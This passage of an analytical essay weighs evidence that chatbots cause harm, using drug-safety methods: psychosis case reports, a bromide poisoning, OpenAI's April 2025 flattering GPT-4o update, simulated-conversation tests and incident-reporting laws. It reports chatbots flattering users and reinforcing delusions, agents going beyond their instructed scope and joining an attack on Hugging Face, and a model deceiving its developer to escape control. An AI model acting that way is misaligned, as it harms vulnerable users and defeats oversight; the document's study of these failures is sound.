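- Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s and print excerpts of his conversations. The chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice, but the doctors attributed the episode itself to drugs.
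- Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a girl of 13 whose parents found thousands of messages going back three months. The chatbot's replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers, and she arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur. She also had a fever and fluctuating confusion, which can come from a physical illness, and doctors investigated that too.
- Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a man of 19 who started spending most evenings with a chatbot after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and begun treatment. The chatbot can't have caused an illness that he already had, though it might have kept him from recovering.

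The match between the girl's delusions and the chatbot's replies is the best evidence in the three cases, because ordinary illness would not explain it. It suggests that the chatbot shaped what she believed, but that is different from making her ill. The whooping-cough vaccine raised a similar problem, because it brought on fits in children who already had a mutation that causes epilepsy.

Her chatbot use is weak evidence of causation by itself. Aquilina cites a survey of almost 11,000 teenagers in which 25% had used chatbots for mental health support, so a teenager with psychosis would often have used one by coincidence. As with Bendectin, exposure can multiply the odds that the chatbot was the cause by four at most.

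Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that the chatbot's flattery and false statements act on people who are already vulnerable. This mechanism is plausible, and they call it provisional. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, concludes that the reports can suggest such mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

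Health records are a better starting point than published cases because people other than the patient's own doctor can search them. A Danish team searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 in whom chatbot use seemed to have done harm, most often by strengthening delusions. Doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots, so the true number could be much larger. But the notes provide no comparison with similar patients who did not use chatbots.

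Experiments can show what the system does without putting a patient at risk. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung et al., 2025) tested eight language models in a total of 128 simulated conversations in which a user's delusions grew stronger. The models tended to go along with the delusions, and in 51 of the conversations they never suggested help or caution. This is good evidence about those models, some of which developers have since replaced. The experiment can't show how many real users would fall ill, because its users were simulated.

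### Bromide

The bromide case is the closest to a drug harm. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had paranoia and hallucinations, and his blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. For three months he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide bought online, to remove chloride from his diet.

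Bromide poisoning was a familiar reason for psychiatric admission a century ago, when many medicines contained bromide, but it is now very rare. In one case, a blood test showed that bromide had poisoned a man, who recovered over three weeks in hospital. The blood test does not show why he took bromide. He told the doctors that he had consulted ChatGPT, but they never saw the conversation. The chatbot may have recommended eating bromide, or he may have misread an answer about another use, such as cleaning.

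The doctors then asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride. Its answer included bromide and noted that the context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know, which they thought a doctor would have done. The answer makes his account believable, since hardly anybody would otherwise think of eating sodium bromide. But the doctors did not know which version he had used or how he had worded the question. Although the evidence that bromide made him ill is conclusive, the evidence that the chatbot suggested it is about as good as a patient's recollection of which tablet she took.

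### Three days of flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users quickly complained that it praised almost anything they wrote, including bad or dangerous ideas. The company changed the system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The restoration took about a day, and the excessive flattery receded.

Rolling back the update was a much cleaner dechallenge than stopping a drug. The previous version was available unchanged, and it replaced the new one for everybody at about the same time. The rollback left little doubt that the update was responsible, but it did not show which part, because OpenAI had combined several changes. The company later said it thought a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the one that had kept flattery in check, and that other changes might have contributed.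 Its tests before release had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

The reversal also didn't show whether the flattery had harmed anyone's mental health. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. At the usual rate, about 1,100 of them would have had a first episode of psychosis in any three days. If the update had doubled that risk, another 1,100 people would have fallen ill, but nobody was counting such cases across the world's hospitals.

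### Replays, versions and copies

Because engineers can rerun a model safely, they can also change one thing at a time. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have used the internet if the instructions had said clearly which systems were in scope. It could test this by rerunning the exercises with clearer instructions.

When a user has died, investigators can replay only the chatbot's half of the conversation. Even that half can vary, because the model picks its words partly at random. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 200 times, ten replays have a 95% chance of missing it, and an investigator would need about 600 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A pharmacist can usually find out which tablet a patient took, but the company may have changed the chatbot's model or instructions since the event while keeping the same name.

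Failures by many copies of an AI may not be independent cases. Greenblatt counts about 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face, but they read each other's messages and ran mostly on one model, so they are closer to one case than to 700. Anthropic's four runs against the same company also started from the same exercise with the same fault. They show that the failure was repeatable in that situation, but independent evidence would have to come from other exercises, and preferably from other models.

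The records belong to the developer. A doctor who suspected practolol could ask colleagues about their patients, whereas the Australian agency depended on OpenAI to tell it what the agent had done.

### What developers must report

Several governments now require some of this information. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act sets deadlines for a first report, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches and ten for a death. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. From January 2027, New York's law will allow 72 hours.

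Under these laws, as with a list of designated medical events, one event is enough to require a report. European regulators list a condition mainly because it is serious and medicines often cause it, while the AI laws choose events mostly by severity. California's definition covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. In certain circumstances, it also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control. The Medicare breach injured nobody and would probably not have qualified on the first two grounds, although a regulator would want to see an early case like it.

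European AI rules also require a developer to form a view of the cause before it knows whether to report, because they define an incident as serious if an AI system directly or indirectly led to the harm. A drug report needs only a suspicion that the drug caused the harm, and American reports of deaths after covid-19 vaccination did not need even that. If developers reported only the suicides they believed their chatbots had caused, regulators would receive very few reports.

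A separate California law requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. The reports will not count deaths, but regulators will get a rough idea of how many conversations lead to a referral, which they cannot learn from lawsuits.

Gailmard, Spence and Ho (2025), in *Adverse Event Reporting for AI*, recommend a government system for collecting reports of harm, like those for medicines. Some parties would have to report, and others could report voluntarily. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told the parliamentary inquiry it would welcome this.

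A database of this kind would inherit the weaknesses of spontaneous reports, and its counts would depend even more on how hard people had looked for cases. By October 2026 OpenAI's public page listed 19 incidents, most of which happened in May or June and came to light months later (Forlini). Information Age reports that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day on searching its records and had notified over 100 organisations. A developer that had never searched its records would have an empty page, so comparing developers by their number of reports would favour the ones that searched least.
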